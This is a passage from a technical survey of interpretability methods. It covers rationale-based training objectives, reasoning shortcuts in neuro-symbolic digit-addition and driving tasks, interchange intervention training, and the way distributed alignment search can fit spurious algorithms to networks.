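The shortcut matched the right class in 50, 80 or 95 per cent of the 20,000 training images. One test set had the same correlation, and in another the shortcut was random. The networks were a ResNet18 (a standard convolutional network), trained from scratch, and a vision transformer already trained on other images. Each was trained with the four objectives from VisFIS, separately and together. In the table, $x_r$ is the item on a plain background, $x_{-r}$ is the image with the item covered, and $U$ gives every class the same probability. CE is the usual classification loss, and KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another.

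| Objective | Use of the rationale | Added loss |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Augmentation | $\text{CE}(f(x_r), y)$ |
| Uncertainty | Augmentation | $\text{KL}(f(x_{-r}), U)$ |
| Invariance | Attribution penalty | $\lVert \phi \circ (1 - r) \rVert_1$ |
| Alignment | Attribution penalty | $1 - \cos(\phi, r)$ |

Ordinary networks used the shortcuts, and the stronger the correlation in training, the less accurate they were when the shortcut was random. Sufficiency improved accuracy on that test by up to 4.8 percentage points on average, while uncertainty rarely helped. Sufficiency worked best against the coloured squares and the strongly correlated backgrounds, which disappear when only the item is kept. It was weaker against the tint, because the item is tinted too.

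The attribution penalties improved average accuracy by at most 1.6 points, but they raised plausibility, the share of attribution that falls on the item, by up to 14 points on average. The plausibility gain is less impressive than it sounds because, if the attributions add up to 1, the invariance loss equals 1 minus that share, so the penalty trains the network on nearly the same measure used to evaluate it. The gains were also clearest for attribution methods that use gradients, as the penalty does. They were weaker and less consistent for methods that cover parts of the image and measure how the output changes.

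The benefits of the four objectives were not additive when all four were combined, although Dembinsky and colleagues did not tune the combination as a whole. The transformer showed the same general pattern, with less room for improvement.

For each objective, they reported the value of $\lambda$ that gave the highest accuracy on the test with random shortcuts, so all the accuracy gains are probably somewhat larger than they would be on new data. The attribution penalties gained little even with this advantage, which strengthens the negative finding.

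Dembinsky and colleagues also tested the networks on images that showed only the item or only the shortcut. Sufficiency produced the most reliable shift towards the item. However, it trains the network on images of the item against a plain background, and the test images are of the same kind, so some of the improvement may reflect familiarity with such images. The test with random shortcuts is better evidence because it uses complete images. A control with randomly placed masks would have shown how much of the 4.8 points depended on the rationale and how much on hiding most of the picture.

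Dembinsky and colleagues measured faithfulness by altering pixels in order of importance and checking whether the predicted class changed. None of the objectives reliably improved it. In the ResNet trained with the strongest background shortcut, the sufficiency objective improved accuracy and reliance on the item but made the explanations from all six attribution methods less faithful. With the strongest patch shortcut, the combined objectives improved accuracy, reliance and plausibility, but faithfulness fell. The researchers suggest that the explanations had shifted towards the item more than the network's behaviour had.

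### What an explanation is worth after it has been a target

These results support a general argument against relying on trained explanations. Dembinsky and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. A plausible explanation is evidence of good reasoning only if a network that reasons well is more likely to produce one than a network that uses a shortcut. The penalty removes much of this difference.

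Hypothetical numbers show how much a penalty can weaken attributions as evidence. Suppose that, with ordinary training, attributions centre on the item in 80 per cent of the networks that rely on it and in 10 per cent of those that rely on a shortcut. If both kinds of network are equally common, a network whose attributions centre on the item has a probability of $0.8/(0.8 + 0.1)$, or 89 per cent, of relying on it. If a penalty raises the two figures to 95 and 90 per cent, the probability falls to $0.95/(0.95 + 0.90)$, or 51 per cent. The penalty may also make reliance on the item more common, so the network could well be better than before, but its attributions are no longer good evidence that it relies on the item.

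It seems that researchers can still judge the network by its behaviour, using tests kept out of training. The evidence for explanation-guided learning included such tests from the start. Ross and colleagues randomised the grey squares, as well as inspecting gradients, to show that their penalty worked. Attribution methods kept out of training can also help, as they did for Ferreira and colleagues, though a method similar to the one in the penalty may fail in the same ways.

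A behavioural test still has to break the right correlation. In the tint example, suppose a researcher erases the patch but leaves the tint. The original network's score falls by 2 and the penalised network's score does not change, so the penalised network passes even though real patches still skew its score. The researcher also has to choose $\lambda$ without using the test set, or the test set becomes an optimisation target too.

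Passing one test may be a poor predictor of passing another. Ying and colleagues measured how well various scores on familiar data predicted accuracy on shifted data across many networks. Accuracy from the important regions alone had a correlation of 0.33 with accuracy on shifted data, compared with 0.86 for ordinary accuracy. Adding all their measures of correct reasoning to ordinary accuracy did not improve the prediction. A clinic that wants to know whether patches mislead its network would therefore do best to photograph malignant lesions with and without real patches and compare the network's diagnoses.

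## Logical rules as a fixed layer or as a penalty: the digit-addition task

Experts can often state how concepts determine an answer, for instance that a car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. Neuro-symbolic systems combine a neural network with such rules. In digit addition, a common test for these systems, the network sees two images of handwritten digits and the training label gives only their sum. The designer supplies the rule of addition and hopes that the network will learn to read the digits in order to get the sums right. The network could then explain its answers in terms people understand, for example that the sum is 5 because the digits are 3 and 2.

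### Two places for the same rule

The digit reader is a neural network that produces ten probabilities for each image, one for each value from 0 to 9. Let $p_1(a)$ be the probability that the first image shows $a$, and $p_2(b)$ the probability that the second shows $b$. DeepProbLog, a programming language that joins neural networks to probabilistic logic, puts the rule in a fixed layer on top of the reader. The layer adds up the probabilities of all pairs with a given sum $y$:

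$$P(y) = \sum_{a+b=y} p_1(a)\,p_2(b).$$

Training minimises $-\log P(y)$ for the correct sum. The layer has no weights to learn, so the whole learning signal goes to the reader.

Suppose the images show 3 and 2, which sum to 5. For the first image, the reader assigns probabilities of 0.5 to 3, 0.3 to 4 and 0.2 to 8. For the second, it assigns 0.6 to 2 and 0.2 each to 1 and 9. Only 3 + 2 and 4 + 1 make 5, so $P(5) = 0.30 + 0.06 = 0.36$, with 83 per cent coming from 3 + 2 and 17 per cent from 4 + 1. Training pushes the first image's probabilities towards these shares, so 3 rises towards 0.83, 4 falls towards 0.17 and 8 falls towards zero.

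The layer converts the sum into provisional digit labels, but these depend on which digits the digit reader already rates as most probable. If the reader had initially rated 4 and 1 as most probable, the same calculation would have reinforced that mistake.

Semantic loss puts the rule in the training loss instead. In the version that Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, describe, the network produces digit probabilities and also its own probability $q(y)$ for the sum. The loss is

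$$-\log q(y) + \mu\Big(-\log \sum_{a+b=y} p_1(a)\,p_2(b)\Big),$$

where $\mu$ sets the weight of the penalty. The term in brackets is exactly the loss that DeepProbLog minimises, so it sends the digit probabilities the same signal. The two methods differ after training, when semantic loss drops the rule and the network gives the sum directly.

Logic Tensor Networks also use a penalty, but they calculate it with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. A common version combines two degrees of truth, $a$ and $b$, by using $ab$ for "and" and $a + b - ab$ for "or". In the example, "3 and 2, or 4 and 1" is true to degree $0.30 + 0.06 - 0.018 = 0.342$, and the loss is $1 - 0.342 = 0.658$. For new images, the system takes the most probable digits and chooses the sum that best satisfies the rule, so it still uses the rule after training.

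Where the rule is placed affects how faithful an explanation is. DeepProbLog's digit probabilities form a concept bottleneck, so an explanation that cites them describes the real computation. With semantic loss, the sum has its own output, which may disagree with the predicted digits. Neither placement guarantees concept validity, which here means that the network classifies an image of a 3 as a 3.

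### Sixty ways to read four digits

Suppose the training data contain only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, each with thousands of different images, and that the network classifies each image separately and assigns the same value to every image of the same digit. The values for 4 and 5 can add up to 9 in 10 ways, and the values for 3 and 2 can add up to 5 in 6 ways. So 10 × 6 = 60 assignments of values to these digits fit the data, and only one is intended.

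In one of the other 59, the network reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4. It obeys the rule of addition and its answers are right, because 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, call this a reasoning shortcut: the model fits the training labels as well as any model can, but its concepts do not match the true ones. An explanation that the sum is 9 because the digits are 3 and 6 would be faithful to the network's computation but wrong about the images. This is worse than leakage, where a concept score can be correct but carry extra information. The mistake shows up only with a new combination, such as 4 + 3, which this network would answer with 4.

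Further sums remove readings, but some remove none.

| Training sums | Readings that fit |
|---|---|
| 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5 | 60 |
| Also 5 + 3 = 8 | 6 |
| Also 4 + 2 = 6 | 6 |
| Also 5 + 5 = 10 | 1 |

The fourth sum, 4 + 2 = 6, adds no information because it follows from the first three. The fifth forces the network to read 5 correctly, which then determines the other digits one by one.

### When correct rules and unlimited data are not enough

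Marconato, Vergari and colleagues give a general formula for the count. Let $g$ be a combination of true concepts, $\beta$ the rule that turns concepts into an answer, and $\alpha$ a reading that turns true concepts into the ones the network reports. The number of readings that fit is

$$\sum_{\alpha} \mathbb{1}\big[\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \text{ for every } g \text{ in the training data}\big].$$

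The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and any total above 1 means that shortcuts exist. Adding more images of the same combinations does not change the total. The total can fall if the training data cover new combinations, if the rule separates more combinations, or if the network can represent fewer readings. Another loss term can also rule out some readings.

For some rules, a network can learn the wrong concepts even if it is trained on every possible combination. Suppose the label is whether two binary digits differ. A network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 still labels all four pairs correctly. The driving rule has the same problem, since a car that mistakes pedestrians for red lights still stops whenever it should. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues imagine reusing the car's concepts in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, which would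 then drive on when there were pedestrians in the road.

Addition is more favourable. If the network processes each image separately, training on all 100 pairs of digits leaves only the intended reading, because 0 + 0 = 0, 1 + 1 = 2 and so on determine each digit. But a network that processes both images together can replace any pair with another that has the same sum, so the formula gives about $5 \times 10^{78}$ readings that fit.

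Marconato, Vergari and colleagues trained such networks on all the pairs until they had 30 nearly perfect models for each method. Shortcuts affected 96.7 per cent of the models with DeepProbLog, 82.9 per cent with semantic loss and 100 per cent with Logic Tensor Networks. When they made the networks read the digits separately, none of the models had shortcuts. This fix is easy to apply to digits, which arrive as separate images. A street scene must first be divided into objects, and the tools that do this make mistakes.

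### Does the placement of the rule matter?

All three methods were affected in that experiment, and Marconato, Morettin and colleagues explain why. Once the network is certain of its digits, all three methods evaluate the rule in the same way. If it reads 4 and 5 as 3 and 6, DeepProbLog gives the sum 9 a probability of 1, semantic loss adds no penalty, and the fuzzy rule is completely true, so none of the losses favours the intended digits. Moving the rule may change which reading the network learns, and the methods can differ over readings that mix several possibilities, but they share every shortcut in which the network is certain.

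Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, partly disagree. They encode rules as a matrix in which each entry stands for a specific statement, and they report fewer shortcuts than with earlier methods. One of their tasks uses only the values 0 to 4 and has four training sums, 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. Three ways of assigning values to the digits fit all four sums.

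Their encoding, however, is stricter than addition. If the sum is 5, it requires the first image to be a 2 and the second a 3, whereas addition would also allow 3 and 2, or 4 and 1. Since each sum in this task comes from a single pair, the encoding in effect gives the network the digit labels. Some or all of the improvement could therefore come from this extra knowledge rather than from how the rule is attached.

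They also describe a weakness of penalties for breaking if-then rules. A network has no labelled 6s, but it is given the rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. The network can satisfy this rule by never recognising an upside-down image as a 9, in which case it learns nothing about 6s.

### How hard it is to rule out shortcuts

A designer would like to know before training whether a task allows shortcuts. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) proves that deciding whether a task is free of them is coNP-complete, even if one considers only readings that give each class a different value. A proposed shortcut is quick to check against the rules, but showing that there is none means excluding every alternative, which in the worst case is as hard as showing that a logical formula has no solution.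 Unless P = NP, no algorithm can do this in polynomial time for every task. Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, and finding the smallest set of extra constraints from a given list that removes them is NP-hard.

Simple checks for shortcuts, such as testing whether any two concepts can be swapped without breaking a rule, can miss some. Suppose the digits are 0, 1 and 2, and the rules say that the second digit is one more than the first and the third is one more than the second, with 0 following 2. Every swap breaks a rule, but a model can still read all three digits as one higher without breaking any.

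The worst case need not be typical. Takemura and colleagues used a logic solver to search eight benchmark tasks for shortcuts, and each search took under a second. A task with ten digit classes had 35 shortcuts, only one of which gave every class a different value. For two driving tasks, the search stopped at its limit of 10,000 shortcuts. Those searches used only a few made-up examples, so the full training data may well allow fewer shortcuts.

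### What the remedies cost

The two original sums, with their 60 readings, give a rough idea of what each remedy can do.

| Remedy | Extra cost | Readings left |
|---|---|---|
| Label the 5s | Labels for one digit | 6 |
| Label the 5s and the 3s | Labels for two digits | 1 |
| Also predict whether the first digit is larger | A second label per pair | 15 |
| Also predict the product | A second label per pair | 4 |
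| Reconstruct the images from the concepts | A second network, but no labels | 36 |

Reconstruction adds a decoder that has to redraw each image from the value the network read and a description of the handwriting. If the network reads both 3s and 4s as 3, the decoder can't tell which to draw. This rules out readings that merge two digits, but not those that swap them. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues say that adding the product leaves only the intended reading. That seems to be a mistake, because swapping 4 with 5, or 3 with 2, changes neither the sum nor the product.

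Adding a task can still work very well. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues trained models on a small set of digit pairs to predict the sum, the product or both. With DeepProbLog, the F1 score for the digits, out of 100, was 0 with sums alone, 37.6 with products alone and 99.8 with both. The difficulty is finding a second task that uses the same concepts and has labels.

### Prototypes and partial labels

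A few concept labels may achieve less in practice than the count suggests, because a flexible network can fit the labelled images and go on misreading the rest. Prototypes are meant to prevent this. The network turns each image into a list of numbers $z$, and the prototype $m_c$ of a digit $c$ is the average of these lists over its labelled images. The probability of each digit then depends on how close the new image is to each prototype:

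$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{-\lVert z - m_c \rVert^2}}{\sum_{c'} e^{-\lVert z - m_{c'} \rVert^2}}.$$

Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons: Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts via Prototypical Neurosymbolic AI*, tested this with one labelled image per digit. The training data contained only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs, eight with both digits even and eight with both odd. The table gives F1 scores for the digits as percentages.

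| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Reconstruction | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| Entropy term | 1 | 1 | 55 |
| Labels for every 4 and 9 | 1 | 22 | 12 |
| All three of these | 98 | 35 | 95 |
| Prototypes | 96 | 98 | 95 |

The entropy term encourages the network to use all ten values about equally often. Neither this term nor reconstruction needs labels, but both did little on their own except in one case.

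The comparison with concept labels somewhat favours the prototypes, because they included an example of every digit while the labels covered only two digits. A fairer comparison is with a network that first trained on the same ten images and more than 150 altered copies of them. That network scored 55 with DeepProbLog, so the prototypes themselves do seem to help. But they depend on having an example of each concept. In a task about coloured shapes, the score with DeepProbLog fell from 94 to 65 when one concept had no labelled image and to 42 when two had none.

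### Models that report their uncertainty

If no practical remedy removes the shortcuts, a model can at least indicate which concepts to distrust. An ordinary digit-reading network does this badly. Suppose it is given images of a 3 and a 2, and the data can't determine which is which, so it gives each image equal probabilities of being 3 or 2. Because it treats the images as independent, it also gives 3 + 3 and 2 + 2 a probability of a quarter each, which leaves only a half for the correct sum of 5. Training penalises this justified uncertainty and pushes the network towards confidence in one assignment of digits.

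A method called bears trains several readers, usually 5 to 10, to fit the labels in different ways. One might classify pedestrians as red lights while another classifies red lights as pedestrians. Their average is then uncertain about both concepts but confident about green lights, because the data determine that concept. NeSyDM gets a similar result from a single model that fills in the concepts step by step, so later ones can depend on earlier ones.

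Neither method needs concept labels or corrects the concepts. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues report that bears produces more useful uncertainty estimates than other methods, and that asking people to label the most uncertain concepts reduces the number of labels needed. Agreement between the readers is weaker evidence than disagreement, because they may all have learned the same shortcut.

### Driving scenes

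Marconato, Vergari and colleagues also tested DeepProbLog on BDD-OIA, a set of photographs taken from cars. The model had to choose among four actions (move forward, stop, turn left and turn right). It used 21 yes-or-no concepts, such as whether the road is clear, and rules that connect the concepts to one another and to the actions. The scores are again F1 in per cent.

| Training | Actions | Concepts |
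|---|---|---|
| Action labels only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| With an entropy term | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| With concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| With both | 68.3 | 61.7 |

Concept labels improved concept prediction by 21 points but worsened action prediction by about 3 points. A developer who compared these models only by their driving decisions would choose the one with the entropy term, even though its concepts are much less accurate than those learned with labels. Even with labels, the concepts were far from reliable, partly because many of the annotations needed for left turns were wrong.

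Labelling concepts in every photograph is expensive, but prototypes were not a good substitute. Andolfi and Giunchiglia annotated 126 of the photographs with all 21 concepts. In their set-up, which had a much weaker starting point, prototypes raised the concept score only from 8 to 16 per cent, a gain smaller than the reported spread of about 15 points. The model did merge different concepts much less often, and a measure of this merging fell from 0.82 to 0.35, where 0 is best. A few examples may have helped so much less here than with digits because the obstacles that can block a road vary more in appearance than handwritten 3s do.

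## The same algorithm imposed in training or tested afterwards

The rules for digit addition and driving connect concepts to an answer. Sometimes an expert also knows a step-by-step algorithm for the task and suspects that a network follows it. If it does, the network's activations should contain each of the algorithm's intermediate results. Researchers can train a network to follow the algorithm or test whether a trained network already does. Both approaches use the same experiment, called an interchange intervention.

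### Swapping activations between two runs

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher hypothesizes that it computes $(a + b) + c$ and that a certain group of units holds $a + b$. The researcher runs the network on 1, 2, 3 (the base input) and on 4, 5, 6 (the source input), then runs it on the base again with the group's activations replaced by those from the source run. In the algorithm, this changes $a + b$ from 3 to 9 and leaves $c$ at 3, so the network should output 9 + 3 = 12. If it still outputs 6, the group probably has no effect on the answer. If it outputs 15, the group seems to hold all three numbers or their total.

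One swap is weak evidence. With these inputs, a group that held $b + c$ would also produce 12, because 1 + 11 = 12. The source 4, 5, 7 separates the two hypotheses, since $a + b$ then gives 9 + 3 = 12 and $b + c$ gives 1 + 12 = 13. Researchers therefore use many pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs for which the network and the algorithm agree after the swap:

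$$\frac{1}{|X|^2} \sum_{x,\,x' \in X} \mathbb{1}\big[N(x \leftarrow x') = A(x \leftarrow x')\big].$$

Here $X$ is the set of inputs, $N(x \leftarrow x')$ is the network's output for base $x$ after the swap from source $x'$, and $A(x \leftarrow x')$ is the algorithm's output after the matching swap. If accuracy is 100 per cent over all pairs, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, a simpler description that also predicts what the network does when someone interferes with it.

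A network can answer every input correctly and still fail this test. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, give the example of a network that computes "$p$ and $q$" with two units,

$$h_1 = 0.45p + 0.05q, \qquad h_2 = 0.05p + 0.5q,$$

and answers "true" if $h_1 + h_2 > 1$. It is right about all four inputs. The hypothesis is that $h_1$ holds $p$ and $h_2$ holds $q$. Take the base $p = 0, q = 1$, where $h_2 = 0.5$, and replace $h_1$ with its value for the source $p = 1, q = 0$, which is 0.45. The algorithm now has $p = 1$ and $q = 1$ and answers "true", but the network's total is 0.95, so it answers "false". Each unit contains a little of the other input, and the network needs those small contributions to get above 1. It agrees with the algorithm on 26 of the 32 possible swaps, or 81.25 per cent.

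### Training a network to pass the test

Interchange intervention training turns the test into a loss. The designer decides in advance which activations should hold which variable, and training then penalises the network whenever its output after a swap differs from the algorithm's:

$$\sum_{x,\,x'} L\big(A(x \leftarrow x'),\, N(x \leftarrow x')\big).$$

The weights below the swapped activations receive two corrections, one from the base run and one from the source run. In the example above, a single update raised the interchange accuracy to 100 per cent. Geiger and colleagues prove that if this loss is zero for all pairs, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

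The interchange loss requires the variable to affect the answer in the right way, but leaves the network free to store it in any form. A concept loss, which trains a layer on concept labels, only requires the layer's activations to predict the concept, even if they don't affect the answer in the right way.

The first task in the paper was a grid of four handwritten digits. The top-left digit determines which other digit is the answer. If it is 0 to 3, the answer is the top-right digit, if 4 to 6 the bottom-left, and if 7 to 9 the bottom-right. The training data left out certain digits at each position, such as 1, 2 and 3 at the top right, and the test used the missing arrangements. One of the two main alternatives to interchange training was multi-task training, which taught the network to predict each digit's label from the activations assigned to that digit. The other was data augmentation,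 which swapped quarters of the pictures themselves and used the algorithm to work out the new answers. All the networks in the table got more than 99 per cent of the training examples right.

| Training | Test accuracy | Interchange accuracy on test data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 20.6% |
| Multi-task | 0.0% | 20.5% |
| Data augmentation | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Interchange | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| Interchange and multi-task | 96.0% | 96.6% |
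| Interchange, no swaps between positions | 0.1% | 16.9% |

The last row leaves out swaps between positions, such as replacing the activations for the top-right digit with those for the bottom-left one. Without these swaps, the method fails completely. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from one piece of knowledge, that a digit has the same value wherever it appears. Augmentation conveyed nearly as much of this knowledge through altered pictures.

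It is also unclear whether the chosen activations hold digits. They came from an early layer, each quarter of which lies directly above its own image. Swapping everything the network has stored about a picture of a 7 has the same effect as swapping the value 7. The high scores therefore show that the network uses the pointer correctly, but not that it has recognised the digits by that layer.

In the second task, a network had to turn a command such as "walk to the small red circle" into a series of moves on a grid. Interchange training combined with multi-task training did best on all four kinds of unfamiliar example. For new combinations involving size, it produced exactly the right moves 74.8 per cent of the time, against 41.7 per cent for ordinary training. For unusually long routes, the figures were 25.8 and 5.7 per cent. But after swaps, the best network matched the algorithm on only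 8.5 per cent of those long routes, so the algorithm is a poor explanation of how the network handles them.

The third task gives the best evidence that a model can answer correctly without performing the intended computation. The language model BERT had to decide whether one artificial sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The intended algorithm first works out how the two verb phrases are related. With interchange training at the sixth layer or later, both test accuracy and interchange accuracy were close to 100 per cent. Training with data augmentation also produced perfect answers, but interchange accuracy was very low.

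None of these experiments imposed an irrelevant algorithm of the same form, so they do not show how much of the improvement in accuracy depends on using the right algorithm. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction*, a 2025 application of the method to type 1 diabetes, notes that results can also depend on which variables are assigned to which activations.

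### Searching a finished network for the variables

In a network that is already trained, nobody has assigned activations to variables, and a variable may be spread over many units. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which looks for such a variable by learning a rotation of the activations while keeping the network's weights fixed.

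Suppose a layer of the adding network has two units, and the later layers compute $1.4h_2 - 0.2h_1$. For 1, 2, 3 the activations are $(-0.6, 4.2)$, which gives 6, and for 4, 5, 6 they are $(0.6, 10.8)$, which gives 15. Swapping the first unit gives 5.76 and swapping the second gives 15.24, so neither unit holds $a + b$. But the rotation

$$z_1 = 0.6h_1 + 0.8h_2, \qquad z_2 = -0.8h_1 + 0.6h_2$$

turns the two sets of activations into $(3, 3)$ and $(9, 6)$, which are the values of $a + b$ and $c$. Swapping $z_1$ gives $(9, 3)$. Rotating back gives $h = (3, 9)$, and the network outputs $12.6 - 0.6 = 12$.

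The search for such a rotation starts with an arbitrary one, swaps values in the rotated activations, and adjusts the rotation to bring the network's outputs closer to the algorithm's. Researchers then measure interchange accuracy on new pairs. In the original version, they also had to choose how many dimensions each variable occupies. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), a study of the language model Alpaca, made this number learnable too.

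*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) applied the search to Pythia, a family of language models with saved copies from different points in training. The task was to complete sentences such as "Ann and Ben found a key, and Ben gave it to" with the right name. The proposed algorithm uses one intermediate variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then answers with the other person. In the 410-million-parameter model, the interchange accuracy of rotations rose roughly in step with the model's ability at the task and came close to perfect only at the end of training. The results therefore supported the algorithm as an explanation of the trained network but counted against it for the untrained one.

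Interchange training can make an explanation true by changing the network. This helps someone building a new model, but it cannot explain a model that a hospital already uses, because the training produces a different model. Distributed alignment search can show that an explanation is false of the existing model. Interchange training also makes the swaps a training target, just as penalties make attributions a training target, but swaps on new inputs still test the network's behaviour.

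A high score from the search still needs interpretation. The original paper found activations that perfectly matched a variable for whether one word entails another, but these activations could be split into parts that encoded the identities of the two words, so the network may have been storing the words rather than the relation between them. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that several different algorithms can fit the same network.

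### Flexible maps can fit any algorithm

The definition of causal abstraction does not require activations to be rewritten with a rotation, and a network might store a variable along a curve that no rotation can isolate. A more flexible reversible map might isolate it. However, Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, if reversibility is the only restriction on the map, any algorithm for a task can be made to fit any network that solves the task.

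The adding network illustrates the proof. If every input produces different activations, a map can replace them with codes in which each single number identifies the whole input. Suppose the code for 1, 2, 3 is $(0.1, 0.2)$ and the code for 4, 5, 6 is $(0.7, 0.8)$. Replacing the first number of the first code with that of the second gives $(0.7, 0.2)$, which is not the code of any input. But this mixture identifies both the source and the base, and so determines the algorithm's answer, 12. When converting codes back into activations, the map can send the mixture to any unused activations that make the network output 12. Doing the same for every mixture gives an interchange accuracy of 100 per cent.

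The map is now a table of the algorithm's answers, and the network doesn't have to compute $a + b$ anywhere. The construction requires a list of the possible inputs, so that there are always enough unused activations, and a layer that can produce every answer and has a spare unit. A rotation can't do this because it applies one simple formula to all activations and can't send each mixture to a separate destination.

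The theorem shows that such a map exists, but not that it can be learned from data. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained flexible maps, which were reversible neural networks, on several models. On the task with names, maps with eight layers reached nearly perfect interchange accuracy at every stage of the 410-million-parameter model's training, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. The maps also fitted the algorithm to the two smallest models, which never learned the task, though the fit was worse after training than before. With the same algorithm, the maps reached 100 per cent accuracy on models with random weights, so a good fit could not be evidence that a model had learned the algorithm.

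In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues knew which algorithm each network used because they had imposed it through interchange training. One network was trained to follow "($P$ and $Q$) or ($Q$ and $R$)" and another to follow "$Q$ and ($P$ or $R$)", expressions that always have the same value but suggest different intermediate steps. In the layer used for interchange training, rotations fitted the correct algorithm almost perfectly, but fitted the rival one only about 75 and 65 per cent of the time in the two networks. Flexible maps fitted both algorithms almost perfectly, so their fit did not show which one a network used.

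A third task asks whether two pairs of items are both equal or both unequal. One proposed algorithm for this task copies the first item and does the rest in a single step. Even the flexible maps scored about 50 per cent on this algorithm, no better than guessing. They could fit it almost perfectly on 1,000 training examples, but not on 1.28 million.

### Restricting the map or changing the test

The simplest remedy is to allow only rotations. Sutter and colleagues consider this reasonable if there is independent reason to think the network stores its variables along straight directions. But they cite evidence that language models place the days of the week around a circle and numbers along a helix. So if a search limited to rotations fails, the algorithm may be wrong, or the variable may have a shape that rotations miss. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much flexibility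 to allow.

Another remedy is to test the map on inputs of a different kind. In the main experiment with names, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested with entirely different names, even flexible maps no longer fitted the model with random weights. This makes sense, because a table of answers for particular names is useless for other names. For the trained model, flexible maps still fitted perfectly and rotations fitted reasonably well.

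Testing generalisation seems better than restricting the map, because it doesn't require an assumption about how the network stores information. But testing on new inputs is not enough if they resemble the old ones. On the task with pairs of items, flexible maps scored over 80 per cent on networks with random weights, even though the test inputs were new.

Many philosophers have concluded that a mapping from physical states to steps of a computation must meet strict conditions, because if any mapping is acceptable, almost anything can count as carrying out the computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, warn that lax conditions also allow too many claims about what a system represents. They argue that generalisation and prediction are the most useful guides to which mappings to accept. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal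 Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that agreement between two models under interventions does not by itself show where each variable is represented.

### Linear maps can mislead too

In November 2026, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, showed that restricting the map does not fully solve the problem. Suppose a language model stores the gender of a sentence's subject as $g$ (−1 for "man", 1 for "woman") and its number as $n$. It writes "are" if $n$ is positive and "is" if $n$ is negative, and it ignores $g$ when choosing the verb. Both "man" and "woman" are singular, so $n = -1$ for both. Now use the linear map

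$$z_1 = g, \qquad z_2 = n - g.$$

"Man" becomes $(-1, 0)$ and "woman" becomes $(1, -2)$. Replacing the first number for "man" with that for "woman" gives $(1, 0)$, and converting back gives $n = z_1 + z_2 = 1$, so the model writes "are". The map has connected a direction that distinguishes the inputs to an unrelated direction that controls the output, so the swap makes feminine subjects appear to cause plural verbs. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. In this example, a rotation could raise $n$ only to the borderline value of 0, but they prove that rotations can also produce parasite features under stricter conditions.

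They tested this false rule about gender on a one-billion-parameter Pythia model. Rotations had some effect on the verb, and a slightly freer map, which rotates the activations and then applies any reversible linear map to just two dimensions, had a strong effect. This was in effect a control with false knowledge, and the false rule passed the method's test.

The same thing can happen with a more plausible rule. Llama 3.1 8B, another language model, adds two-digit numbers with over 99 per cent accuracy, and a natural hypothesis is that it computes whether to carry a 1. If so, replacing the carry in 27 + 64 with the carry from 18 + 11, which is 0, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations could not find a variable that behaves this way, but the slightly more flexible map could.

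Sutter and colleagues then removed the two dimensions that the map had found. Accuracy on ordinary additions fell from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, so the model hardly needed them. Removing two random dimensions left accuracy at 99.1 per cent. The swap had shown that these activations could change the answer, but not that the model normally used them. Removal is not conclusive either, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. But the freer map could also use the carry signal to change answers by amounts other than 10, which is hard to reconcile with a real carry.

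The arrangement of the activations was a further clue. For one real feature, whether the subject of an ordinary sentence was singular or plural, the activations for singular and plural inputs already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs. For both parasite features, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the direction that changed the output.

Researchers disagree about when such a swap is misleading. Makelov and colleagues had earlier described swaps that work by activating a direction that is dormant on ordinary inputs, and considered the resulting explanations unfaithful. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine feature may also overlap with directions that later layers ignore, so the overlap alone does not prove that an explanation is unfaithful. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) distinguishes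 harmless departures from a network's usual activations from harmful ones. Parasite features can be harder to detect than dormant directions because the altered activations may resemble those the network produces for other inputs.

Llama may still carry when it adds, even though the carry explanation failed, because it could store the carry in a form that no linear map can isolate. A more flexible search might find that form, but it would again need tests to rule out a spurious fit.

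## After training: expert concepts fitted to a finished network

Experts often have only a list of concepts they expect to matter, such as stripes for recognising a zebra, rather than the algorithm for the whole task that researchers need to search a finished network for its steps. If experts can supply examples of a concept, they can look for it in the network's activations without retraining it. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known method, which represents each concept as a direction in one of the network's layers.

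### From example pictures to a direction

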